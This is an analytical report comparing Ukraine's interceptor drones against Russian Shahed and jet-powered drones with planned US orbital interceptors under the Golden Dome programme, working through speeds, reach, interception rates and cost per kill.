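# Interceptor drones and space-based interceptors as a basis for missile defence

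## What missile defence has to stop, and the two kinds of interceptor

Missile defence means finding, tracking and destroying missiles and armed drones before they reach their targets. Most interceptors are guided missiles launched from the ground, ships or aircraft. Two other kinds have become prominent since 2025. Ukraine has shot down large numbers of propeller-driven attack drones with interceptor drones, which are small uncrewed aircraft that cost a few thousand dollars each. The United States plans to station interceptors in orbit and use them against long-range missiles in the first minutes of flight. President Donald Trump began the American programme, Golden Dome, with an executive order in January 2025.

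### The targets, from slowest to fastest

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a target and explodes there. The best-known model is the propeller-driven Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a data sheet from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists its weight as 200 kg, its range as 1,000 to 2,500 km and its speed as 180 km/h. It used to cruise at 600 to 1,000 metres, but Russia's upgraded version can reach at least 2,000 metres, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia Upgrades Iran-Origin Shahed Drones for Stealthier, Deadlier Attacks on Ukraine*.

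Russia has since fitted jet engines to its Geran drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* puts the top speed of the Geran-3 at about 480 km/h and that of the Geran-4, which appeared in 2026 with a stronger airframe, at about 500 km/h. The Geran-5 reaches 600 km/h, according to *Geran-5*, an article by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. The two newest models can also climb to between 7 and 10 km, according to the Ukrainian member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026). Flying faster burns more fuel, which reduces range. Russia therefore often sends its jet drones against cities a few hundred kilometres from the launch point, so that they can fly fast for most of the way, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026).

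A cruise missile is a winged missile that flies under power through the atmosphere all the way to its target. The line between it and a jet-powered drone has become hard to draw. In November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence put the speed of an upgraded Geran-5, a Russian drone, at up to 1,000 km/h and classed it as a miniature cruise missile, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026). Most cruise missiles fly at about that speed or somewhat slower. They also stay close to the Earth's surface, which leaves defenders very little time. Over the United States, defenders would have to use some of that time to tell the missiles apart from civilian aircraft, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense*.

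A rocket accelerates a ballistic missile for a short time. After the engines stop, the missile coasts along an arc, like a thrown stone, until it comes down on its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a speed of about 3 km/s for missiles with a range of about 1,000 km, roughly the upper limit of the short-range class. On the arc that needs the least energy, such a missile climbs to about 250 km, a quarter of its range, and lands around eight minutes after launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, has a range of more than 5,500 km. Its warheads travel at over 7 km/s, mostly in space, and would take about 40 minutes to get from North Korea to Boston.

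A defender's warning time depends on the sensor as well as the target. Ukraine's Swedish-made Giraffe ground radars can detect targets up to 100 km away, and a Swedish radar aircraft flying at 6,000 metres can detect them at 300 to 400 km, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. The table below gives warning times for drones, calculated by dividing 100 km and 300 km by the drone's speed. Against a cruise missile, the curvature of the Earth shortens the ground radar's range. An antenna 10 metres up has a line of sight to a missile flying at 50 metres only within about 42 km. The times for ballistic missiles are total flight times, the first part of which passes before the missile is detected.

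| Target | Speed | Flight height | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 180 km/h | 0.6 to 2 km | 33 min (ground radar), 100 min (airborne radar) |
| Jet-powered attack drone | 500 km/h | up to 7–10 km | 12 min (ground), 36 min (airborne) |
| Cruise missile | up to 1,000 km/h | close to the surface | 2.5 min (ground), 18 min (airborne) |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 3 km/s (about 11,000 km/h) | up to about 250 km | about 8 min |
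| ICBM | over 7 km/s (about 25,000 km/h) | over 1,000 km at the top of its arc | about 40 min |

The ICBM, the fastest weapon in the table, thus gives more warning than a cruise missile does. It is still difficult to stop because the part of its flight when it is easiest to destroy lasts only a few minutes.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phase

In the boost phase, the missile's engines burn and it climbs. This takes three to five minutes for current ICBMs. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The missile releases its warhead or warheads, along with spent stages, scraps of insulation and any decoys, and all of it coasts through space for another 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at a height of about 100 km, and lasts about a minute.

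Midcourse is the longest of these, and the American interceptors now based in Alaska and California work in it. There is no air to slow anything down, so a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path at the same speed, and the defender has to tell them apart. Air resistance strips the decoys away on re-entry, but according to the American Physical Society this happens only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A terminal defence therefore needs very fast interceptors close to the target and can protect only a limited area, such as one city or one military base.

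Intercepting a missile in its boost phase is appealing because the missile is still a single large object with a bright exhaust plume, and stopping it can stop every warhead on board. Lockheed Martin, which is developing such weapons, argues in *Extending the Shield Upward* (2026) that one hit during boost can achieve as much as a whole barrage later on. The physics supports this argument, but *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that a hit on the booster does not necessarily destroy the warhead, which may fly on and come down short of its target, possibly in an allied country. To keep it off friendly territory, the interceptor usually has to strike several seconds to several tens of seconds before the engines would have stopped, which shortens a window of three to five minutes.

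### The two interceptors

An interceptor drone is a small uncrewed aircraft built to destroy another aircraft or a missile in flight by ramming it or exploding beside it. Typically, a radar or a network of sensors finds the target, a crew launches the drone towards it, and a pilot on the ground flies the drone by video link. The pilot may also handle terminal guidance, the steering in the last moments before impact, or software may do so by following the target through the drone's camera. Ukraine's interceptor drones have a top speed of around 300 km/h, according to IntelliNews' *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors*. A swarm is properly a group of drones that coordinate among themselves, though writers often use the word for any large number of drones, including a mass of individually piloted ones.

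A space-based interceptor is a satellite carrying a rocket-propelled vehicle that destroys a missile by hitting it. The vehicle needs no explosive because the two collide at several kilometres a second. Lair and colleagues, using a method of the physicist David Wright, estimate that a satellite able to fire its interceptor at 4 km/s would weigh 715 kg. This includes 95 kg for the fuelled vehicle that hits the missile, 415 kg for its booster rocket, and 205 kg for a housing that powers and protects the interceptor until it fires. The satellites must orbit only 300 to 500 km up to reach a missile in time, and traces of atmosphere at that height drag them down within about five years, according to the Congressional Budget Office analysis quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

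### How far each can reach

An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time available, which is what remains of the target's exposed flight after the defender has detected the target, identified it and decided to fire.

Suppose a small ground radar detects a Shahed-136 when it is 35 km from its target, a power station. At 180 km/h, the Shahed will arrive in 11.7 minutes. If the defenders take two minutes to launch an interceptor drone, it has 9.7 minutes to fly. At 300 km/h, or 5 km a minute, it can reach the power station before the Shahed does from anywhere within about 48 km. Against a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h, the interceptor would have only 2.2 minutes and could cover 11 km. It would also be too slow to catch the jet-powered drone from behind, so it would have to start ahead of it.

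For an orbital interceptor the clock starts when the missile lifts off and stops when its engines burn out. The release time, which runs from the missile's launch to the moment the defender fires an interceptor at it, comes off the total. It cannot shrink to nothing, because cloud can hide a rising missile from satellites until it is about 7 km up, and the defender then needs some seconds to judge where it is heading. The American Physical Society expects a usable aiming point about 65 seconds after the launch of a liquid-fuelled ICBM and 45 seconds after that of a solid-fuelled one, which burns faster. Lair and colleagues allow for better sensors and also consider 30 seconds. Against a hypothetical fast-burning missile whose engines run for 100 seconds, an interceptor at 4 km/s then has a reach of

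4 km/s × (100 s − 30 s) = 280 km.

If the engines burn for 190 seconds, the figure they assume for the missiles in China's new silos, the reach grows to 640 km.

The orbital interceptor flies 48 times as fast as the drone, yet in the 100-second case it reaches less than six times as far, because it has only 70 seconds to fly and the drone has nearly ten minutes. Both estimates favour the defender. The drone figure ignores wind, climbing and battery life. The orbital figure assumes full speed from the first instant and ignores the distance the interceptor must descend, which matters a good deal when the satellite is 300 km up. The satellite's orbital speed of nearly 8 km/s moves the area within reach along the orbit but does not enlarge it.

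### A few platforms or thousands of satellites

A satellite in low orbit cannot stay over a launch site. With a reach of 280 km, it would have the site in range for little more than a minute on each pass. The defender therefore needs a constellation, a set of satellites spread over many orbits so that some are always near the site.

Designers could mount many interceptors on each of a few large, expensive platforms, or give every interceptor its own small satellite. A few platforms would leave long gaps in coverage and give an opponent few targets to attack. Thousands of small satellites can close the gaps, but the owner has to keep launching replacements for as long as the defence operates. The United States has opted for large numbers. In his order, Trump asked for "proliferated" interceptors, and Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes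 agreements worth up to $3.2 billion that the US Space Force awarded to 12 companies in April 2026, with a demonstration due by 2028. It is unclear whether mass production will follow. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told lawmakers that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors in orbit unless it could do so affordably (Defense One, 2026).

### Rivals for money, or answers to different threats

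People disagree about whether it makes sense to compare the two interceptors. Those who see them as rival uses of money look first at the cost exchange, the ratio of what the defender spends to stop a weapon to what the attacker spends to send it. At the prices UNITED24 Media gives, a defender who fires a $5 million Patriot PAC-3 missile at a $100,000 Shahed spends fifty times as much as the attacker. With an interceptor drone, the defender spends less than the attacker. On this reasoning, a government with a limited budget should spend it on defences with a favourable cost exchange, and should judge a constellation of interceptors in orbit by the same test.

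Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, rejects the test. Mitchell argues that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents, and that cheap interceptors offer no meaningful defence against ballistic missiles in any number. Mitchell is defending ground-based missiles such as Patriot and does not discuss satellites, but the same reasoning would apply to them. If drones and orbital interceptors face different threats, a good result for one is not an argument against the other. This reasoning would not show that orbit is the right place to stop ballistic missiles from.

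Three measures matter on either view: cost, resilience and autonomy. Cost includes both the cost exchange and the yearly expense of keeping a defence in place, whether or not anyone attacks. Resilience is how well the defence keeps working when an opponent tries to break it. An opponent may jam interceptor drones or use faster targets. Threats to satellites include anti-satellite weapons, which destroy, damage or disable satellites and can be fired from the ground, the air or orbit. Autonomy is the share of detecting, deciding and steering that machines do without a person, and it depends largely on the time available. The shortest release time that Lair and colleagues consider, 15 seconds, would leave practically no time for a human decision, and they warn that a system that quick might fire on a peaceful space launch.

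## Ukraine's interceptor drones against propeller-driven attack drones

The Shahed-136 is slow enough for a small drone to catch, and Russia launches far more of them than Ukraine can afford to stop with missiles. Russia launched 3,681 Shaheds and decoys in the first 20 days of June 2025, as Kunyzkyj reported in *Are interceptor drones Ukraine's best option against Russia?* (2025). A year earlier the average was about 600 a month. The mid-2025 waves overwhelmed Ukraine's missile defences faster than its allies could resupply them, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). Within months interceptor drones went from an experiment to the fastest-growing part of the country's air defence.

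### One interception, step by step

Before any target appears, an interceptor crew drives to its position, sets up its equipment and tests the drone, the controls and the radio links. An experienced team needs 10 to 30 minutes for this, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Як дрони-перехоплювачі полюють на "Шахеди"*, a guide to how interceptor drones hunt Shaheds. The crew then tells a duty officer that it is ready, and waits. TAF Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told RBC-Ukraine that a typical crew has a pilot, a navigator and several specialists who run the crew's own radar.

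Radars and acoustic sensors detect approaching drones. Ukraine's RADA radars can track targets at 10 to 35 km, depending on the target, but radar coverage of the country is far from complete, according to UNITED24 Media. Software combines the sensor data into a single picture, and the crew receives a launch order with the target's approximate position, height, speed and heading. Some crews can pass a target to the next crew when it leaves their sector.

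An interceptor drone's chance of catching a Shahed also depends a good deal on where the Shahed is at launch. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains only 120 km/h, or 2 km a minute, on a Shahed flying away from it at 180 km/h. If the Shahed has passed over the crew and is 10 km away at launch, the chase takes five minutes and ends 25 km from the crew, which is roughly as far as the best-known Ukrainian model can fly. The crew therefore has a little over three minutes to launch after the Shahed passes overhead, and less in practice because the interceptor must also climb. If the crew launches while the Shahed is still approaching, the two aircraft approach each other at 480 km/h and the pilot can choose where to turn in behind it.

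According to RBC-Ukraine, the hardest part comes after take-off. Radar guides the pilot to the right area, but the pilot still has to find the Shahed on camera, get onto a collision course and hit it. Most pilots fly by hand and use thermal cameras at night, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's air defenses world class and improving*. Approaching from behind is slower but gives them more time to correct their course. The last 100 metres take three seconds from behind at a closing speed of 120 km/h, compared with three quarters of a second head-on. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in January 2026 that Russia had fitted some of its drones with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots, which suggests that many interceptors do approach from behind.

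On TAF's Octopus-100 interceptor drone, software recognises the Shahed at short range, the pilot presses a button to lock on, and the drone steers itself until impact. Such automation was still unusual in early 2026. The commander of drone operations at Lazar's Group, a National Guard unit known for its interceptions, told Military Times under the call sign Phoenix that the unit's pilots mostly flew manually because, with AI features, "sometimes they just aren't working".

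Bad weather and large waves of attack drones cause many of the remaining difficulties. Welsch writes in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a monthly analysis published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, that pilots have no landmarks to navigate by over the Black Sea, that fog makes this worse, and that up to 50 attack drones can arrive there within 30 seconds. Each interceptor drone flown by hand occupies a pilot for several minutes, so such a wave can easily outnumber the pilots within reach. Better data links help a little by letting pilots work remotely. According to CEPA, one pilot reportedly downed two Shaheds from 500 km away, although somebody must still launch the interceptor near the target's path.

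### The main models

Wild Hornets, a non-profit Ukrainian company, makes the Sting, a four-rotor drone that can reportedly exceed 300 km/h and operate out to about 25 km. Military Times gives its ceiling only as "several thousand feet". A Shahed at 2,000 metres is about 6,600 feet up, so height may matter as much as speed. Company spokesman Alex Roslin said a Sting can cost as little as $1,400 to produce, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*.

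TAF Industries makes the Octopus-100 under licence from Ukraine's defence ministry. The company says its interceptor drones can fly for up to 15 minutes with a 1.2 kg warhead. Their automatic final approach is meant to work even if Russia jams the radio link or the pilot makes a mistake. Welsch noted in June 2026 that Ukraine had ordered 8,000 of them.

The VB140 Flamingo has fixed wings instead of rotors and can engage reconnaissance drones up to 50 km away. Oleh Bukarenko, the head of the company Yartura, told RBC-Ukraine that wings give an interceptor drone more speed and range, while rotors make it more agile. Crews use cheap rotor drones to catch a Shahed in the last kilometres before a power station or a block of flats, and faster models further forward to stop it before it reaches populated areas.

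Reported prices range from $1,000 to $5,000. The lowest figure comes from the title of Livingstone's *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (2026). ZN.ua's *Українська мала ППО*, an article on Ukraine's "small air defence", uses $2,500. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a range of $3,000 to $5,000 in late 2025. These prices are for different models and probably include different things. Roslin's $1,400 is a production cost, and a manufacturer looking for customers has a reason to quote a low figure. Zelensky's range is the safer basis for a calculation.

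### Output and use in 2025 and 2026

Production grew faster than almost anyone outside Ukraine expected, though not always as fast as the government promised. Zelensky had spoken of 500 to 800 interceptor drones a day by November 2025. At the end of October they were not yet protecting Kyiv well, and a drone attack on the night of 26 October killed three people there, according to *One critical shortage keeps Ukraine’s interceptor drones from blocking out Russia’s Shaheds* (Post, 2025). In December Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said that the armed forces were receiving about 950 a day, according to RBC-Ukraine. The ministry later reported an average of more than 1,500 a day for December and January.

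The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reported that more than 20 companies made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and that production capacity had since grown eightfold. The government counted 40,000 in January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. Zelensky said that the factories could make 2,000 a day if they had the money. All of these numbers come from the Ukrainian state, and no outside body has audited them, but they are roughly consistent. The January count works out to about 1,300 a day, a little below the ministry's delivery figure for the same period.

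Use of interceptor drones also grew, from a much lower base. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones of various types. Sorties rose by nearly 55% in March, according to *A war of drones*, an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). That would be about 9,800 sorties.

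Harasym and colleagues also write that interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. They attribute the sortie and kill figures only to "Ukrainian sources" and give no starting date for the count. If February's success rate had held in March, those two months alone would have produced about 3,800 kills. Either the rate fell, or the 3,500 covers a shorter period than the wording suggests. The figure is therefore safer to use as a sign of scale than as the basis for a monthly rate.

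At 1,500 a day, front-line units would receive 42,000 interceptor drones in 28 days, nearly seven times as many as flew in February. Some of the difference must be stock and training, and some units may not report every flight. Still, a shortage of airframes was probably not holding the defence back. Phoenix said, "We just need better radar."

### The share of kills

Ukraine frequently publishes totals of the drones it has stopped, but these combine all methods. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) attributes the October 2026 interceptions to fighter aircraft, helicopters, surface-to-air missiles, mobile gun teams, drone operators and electronic warfare, which includes jamming. It does not list interceptor drones separately. A high national interception rate therefore cannot show how well interceptor drones work.

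Officials have only occasionally given a separate figure for the share of drones shot down by interceptor drones. In February 2026 Colonel Yuriy Cherevashenko of the Air Force put it at 30%, and C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets* quotes him as saying that interceptor drones accounted for "every third drone target" destroyed over Ukraine. His figure excluded missiles, although some reports gave it as a third of all aerial targets. Syrskyi claimed that in the same month interceptor drones accounted for over 70% of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv and the surrounding region. Conditions there are unusually good for interceptor drones because Kyiv gets more radars and crews than most of the country, so the figure should not be taken as representative of Ukraine as a whole.

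The February numbers are consistent with each other. If 1,500 kills were 30% of the total, Ukraine destroyed about 5,000 drones that month by all methods. That total is plausible, because Russia launched 7,503 long-range drones in May, a record, and Ukraine also shoots down reconnaissance drones. Syrskyi and Cherevashenko were therefore using compatible counts, although the counts themselves may be wrong.

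In the newest official statement about the share, from May 2026, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the proportion of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled in four months, according to Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*. The headline is misleading, because the overall interception rate was already far too high to double. Fedorov gave no starting or final percentage. Doubling Cherevashenko's 30% would not be reliable, because that figure covered all drone targets, Fedorov was speaking of Shaheds, and the periods do not match. The share was probably between a third and two thirds by late spring. No more precise estimate is available, and the arrival of large numbers of jet-powered drones since June may have changed the share again.

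### Results against propeller-driven drones

By Welsch's count, Ukraine intercepted 91.5% of Russia's long-range drones in May 2026 with all methods combined, up from 89% in April. The number that got through fell from 1,077 in October 2025 to 634 in May, even though Russia was launching more. The number of places hit fell further, from 979 to 458, partly because more of the drones that got through missed their targets. Welsch thinks better coordination and the new interceptor drones probably raised the interception rate. The timing fits, but Ukraine was also strengthening the other layers of its short-range defence over the same months, and the effects can't be separated.

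Russia then began sending jet-powered drones in large numbers, which pulled the combined rate down. The October figures allow the propeller-driven Shaheds to be looked at alone. Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all models that month and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. They give a rate of 89% for the conventional models and 66% for the jets. The ministry's list has 2,688 jets destroyed, which leaves

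4,859 − 2,688 = 2,171

propeller-driven Shaheds. At a rate of 89%, Russia must have launched about 2,440 of them, and about 270 were not stopped.

The ministry's count of 4,455 propeller-driven drones destroyed in October is about twice the 2,171 Shaheds because it also includes the Gerbera and the Parodiya. Russia mixes these simple foam and plywood decoys into its attacks to exhaust the interceptors and overload the radars. If the ministry and the armed forces count in the same way, about half of the propeller-driven drones that Ukraine destroyed that month were not Shaheds. The outlet Defence-UA had earlier estimated that decoys made up a third of Russia's mass attacks.

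Ukraine stopped 91% of drones without jet engines in the last full week of November, and roughly 70 got through, Vivdych reported in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). So the rate for this older type has held at about 90% since the spring, slightly below the defence ministry's goal of 95% for all drones.

These rates are hard to check independently. Welsch's database corrects for gaps and doubtful reports, but its charts name the Ukrainian Air Force as a source, so it partly relies on the same data. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* instead estimates how many drones hit something. For December 2025, it puts hits at 17% of all launches, or 28% once decoys are excluded. Interception rates that include decoys can therefore mislead, since a defender can raise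 them by shooting down decoys. The estimate also suggests that defences have improved since then, because even if every propeller-driven Shahed that got past them in October 2026 had hit its target, the share would have been only 11%.

### Cost per kill

The cost of a kill is the price of an interceptor drone multiplied by the average number used per kill. The price is known to within a factor of five, and the average number used is even less certain.

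The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine gives a success rate of over 60%, as did Zelensky, presumably from the same data. One success in every 1/0.6 attempts means 1.7 interceptor drones per kill. Wild Hornets claims a rate of 90% for the Sting in early 2026, up from roughly 70% the previous autumn, which means 1.1 per kill. But Syrskyi's totals for February give

6,300 sorties ÷ 1,500 kills = 4.2 sorties per kill,

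a success rate of only 24%.

These figures can all be accurate if they measure different things. A "mission success rate" may exclude flights in which the pilot never found the target, another crew reached it first, or the Shahed changed course. A manufacturer may also be reporting results from its most experienced customers. The sortie figure is a better guide for a national budget because the state also pays for drones that find no target. It may overstate the cost, since a crew that lands an unused drone intact can fly it again. The table shows the cost per kill under each assumption, if every drone is lost after one flight.

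| Unit price | 90% success (Wild Hornets) | 60% success (Security Council) | 4.2 sorties per kill (Syrskyi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | $1,600 | $2,300 | $5,900 |
| $3,000 | $3,300 | $5,000 | $12,600 |
| $5,000 | $5,600 | $8,300 | $21,000 |

Estimates of what a Shahed costs Russia vary just as much. Fox News gives $20,000 to $50,000, CSIS gives $35,000, and UNITED24 Media gives the highest figure, $100,000. At the CSIS price, Russia spends between 1.7 and 22 times as much as Ukraine, depending on the cell of the table. Ukraine spends slightly more than Russia only if the most expensive interceptor drone, the worst success rate and the cheapest Shahed are combined. With $5,000 interceptor drones and a $35,000 Shahed, Ukraine spends no more than Russia as long as crews need at most seven interceptors per kill.

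Claims of a much larger cost advantage tend to rely on favourable assumptions. Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* puts the advantage at "up to 50 times cheaper than a Shahed". Dividing $50,000, the top of the usual price range for a Shahed, by $1,000, the price of the cheapest interceptor drone, gives that figure if every launch succeeds.

Decoys, however, raise the cost of stopping each Shahed, because an interceptor drone costs the same whether it destroys a Shahed or a plywood copy. If half of all kills are decoys, as the October figures suggest, each real Shahed stopped takes 8.4 sorties instead of 4.2, and the cost at Zelensky's prices rises to between $25,000 and $42,000. Russia also has to pay for the decoys, which makes the comparison slightly better for Ukraine, but the two sides are then spending similar amounts. Crews would save more money by telling decoys from Shaheds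 before launching than by using a cheaper airframe.

Even so, shooting down Shaheds with missiles would cost much more. A missile for NASAMS, a Norwegian-American air defence system, costs slightly over $1 million, about 24 times the $42,000 spent on interceptor drones per Shahed. The Security Council's claim that an interceptor drone is more than 25 times cheaper than a Western missile is therefore believable and perhaps even cautious. The contested numbers affect whether Ukraine spends less than Russia, but not whether interceptor drones save it money compared with missiles.

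### What the unit price leaves out

The table includes only the drones that flew. Ukraine made 40,000 interceptor drones in January 2026, which cost $120 million to $200 million in total at $3,000 to $5,000 each. Dividing that total by the 1,500 kills in February gives $80,000 to $133,000 per kill, more than most estimates of the price of a Shahed. This is an upper limit, because crews can use the unflown drones later. But a stock of interceptor drones loses value quickly when the enemy changes its aircraft, and within half a year Russia was launching jet-powered drones that most of these models cannot catch.

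The cost of each kill also includes radars, vehicles, radio equipment, training and pay. Ukraine has not published the annual cost of an interceptor crew. At a hypothetical $300,000 a year, including a share of the radar's cost, a crew would add $3,000 to the cost of each kill if it shot down 100 drones a year, and $30,000, nearly the price of a Shahed, if it shot down ten.

Most crews are closer to the second case, or below it. Of more than 300 Air Force crews, 170 had not shot down any Shaheds in a year and only 66 had shot down more than ten. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, disclosed these numbers, according to Delo.ua's August 2026 article *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році*. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had no kills. These are some of the most credible data on the programme, because an air force has little reason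 to invent figures that embarrass it. However, they cover only Air Force crews and exclude units such as Lazar's Group, which belong to other services.

The Air Force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, said that many of the crews were still learning and that experienced units did far better. Wild Hornets also attributes the Sting's improvement to practice, along with better ground control systems. If inexperience is the main problem, the cost per kill should fall as crews gain practice. Equipment will still fail, because cold drains batteries and Russian jamming cuts control links, which is why Lazar's Group builds its own radios. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using without permission. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection, which left parts of the front unable to intercept anything.

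Some crews are idle because of geography, and experience will not change that. A crew with a reach of 25 km covers a circle of just under 2,000 square kilometres. Covering Ukraine's 600,000 square kilometres once, without overlap, would take about 300 crews, each with one interceptor drone in the air at a time. Russia decides which circles its Shaheds fly through on a given night, and can send dozens through the same one. Ukraine therefore has to place several crews along the likely routes and around the cities, and pay many others to wait for drones that may never come within reach.

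## Jet-powered drones and ballistic missiles over Ukraine in 2026

Russia answered the interceptor drones with faster attack drones. On 4 June 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russia planned to raise the share of jet-powered drones to 50%, as Rushton reported in *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). By late November the share was above 50%. Russia's ballistic missiles got through even more often, and interceptor drones could not stop them.

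### From 350 launches a month to more than 1,000 a week

Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones*. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that by August Russian factories were making around 3,000 Geran-4s and Geran-5s a month. A manager at the Ukrainian manufacturer Grim Tech said in Adamowski's *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones* (2026) that Russia used almost only jet drones against Kyiv because Ukraine's existing interceptors had been stopping about 90% of the older drones.

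In the week of 22 to 28 November, Russia launched 1,126 jet drones, nearly 60% of the more than 1,900 drones it sent. These General Staff figures come from Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026), a Russian-language report by a Ukrainian outlet. The table shows each period's launches as a weekly average. The October total is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 2,688 jet drones destroyed by the 66% destruction rate.

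| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Launched per week | Share stopped | Not stopped, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | about 350 | 80 | no figure | no figure |
| July | 1,500 | 340 | no figure | no figure |
| 1–26 September | 2,730 | 740 | 55% | 330 |
| October | about 4,070 | 920 | 66% | 310 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine was clearly getting better at stopping jet drones. Between September and late November, weekly launches rose by half, yet fewer jet drones got past the defences. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor, said that Ukraine was shooting down "at least 80%" of them, according to Fenbert's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). That would continue the trend, but Drapatyi may have been describing good days. He also said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100% of the slower Shaheds, while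 his own General Staff had reported 91% for slower drones a week earlier.

On 30 September the Air Force announced that Ukraine had stopped a record 84% of jet drones. The figure spread widely, but it covered only one 12-hour daytime raid, in which Ukraine shot down or jammed 146 of 174 jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). In the same raid Ukraine stopped 108 of 111 slower drones, or 97%. A single good day can be misleading, since a third of the jet drones got through over the whole of October.

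The late-November week also shows how much Russia gains from jet engines. By Vivdych's count, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet drones and about 70 others. At that pace, about 1,400 drones a month would get past the defences, more than twice the 634 that Welsch counted for May, when Russia was launching almost as many drones in total. The two counts come from different databases, but that does not explain so large a gap. According to the United Nations, 95% more civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025. Missiles caused some of those deaths, so the increase does not measure the effect of jet drones alone.

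Jet drones may be more common by day than by night. Owl Insight's anonymously written *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counted 6,421 drones in Russia's night attacks in November and classed about 44% as jet-powered. In the daytime raid of 30 September, the share was 61%. These figures may be unreliable, because the report's missile section has Ukraine shooting down more missiles than Russia launched.

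In *A war of drones*, Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the switch. Syrskyi's statement in June suggests that he did foresee it. But Ukraine lacked an interceptor drone that could keep up, and four months later it still did not have one in quantity.

### How speed shrinks the area a crew can protect

Suppose a crew waits at the edge of a town and has to hit an attack drone before it draws level with them. Their radar detects the drone when it still has 30 km to fly to that point, on a course that will pass some distance to one side. The crew needs two minutes to launch. The interceptor then flies sideways to meet the drone, and has until the drone draws level to get there:

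sideways reach = distance the drone still has to fly × interceptor speed ÷ drone speed.

A Shahed at 180 km/h covers 6 km during the two minutes, which leaves 24 km. While it flies that distance, an interceptor drone at 300 km/h could fly 24 × 300 ÷ 180 = 40 km. The interceptor's range of about 25 km is therefore the limit, and the crew can guard a strip 50 km wide, 25 km on either side.

A jet drone at 500 km/h covers almost 17 km before the interceptor takes off. That leaves 13.3 km of the warning distance, so the interceptor's reach falls to 13.3 × 300 ÷ 500 = 8 km, for a strip 16 km wide. The drone's extra speed reduces the reach in two ways, because the drone covers more of the warning distance before launch and then gives the interceptor less time for each kilometre that remains. Closing a 100 km gap would take seven crews against jet drones, compared with two against propeller-driven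 Shaheds.

The jet drones cruise at 450 to 500 km/h but can accelerate to 650 km/h as they approach a target, member of parliament Serhiy Rakhmanin said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026). The next table gives the width of the strip at each speed, and how it changes if the crew has a faster interceptor or launches a minute sooner.

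| Speed of attack drone | 300 km/h interceptor, launch in 2 min | 450 km/h interceptor, launch in 2 min | 300 km/h interceptor, launch in 1 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 50 km | 50 km | 50 km |
| 500 km/h | 16 km | 24 km | 26 km |
| 650 km/h | 8 km | 12 km | 18 km |

Saving one minute before launch helps slightly more than making the interceptor 50% faster, and should cost less. Vivdych, in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026), describes the air war as becoming a contest over reaction time. All of these widths are optimistic because they ignore the climb, and a jet drone may fly at 7 to 10 km, well above the height that most of Ukraine's interceptor drones can reach.

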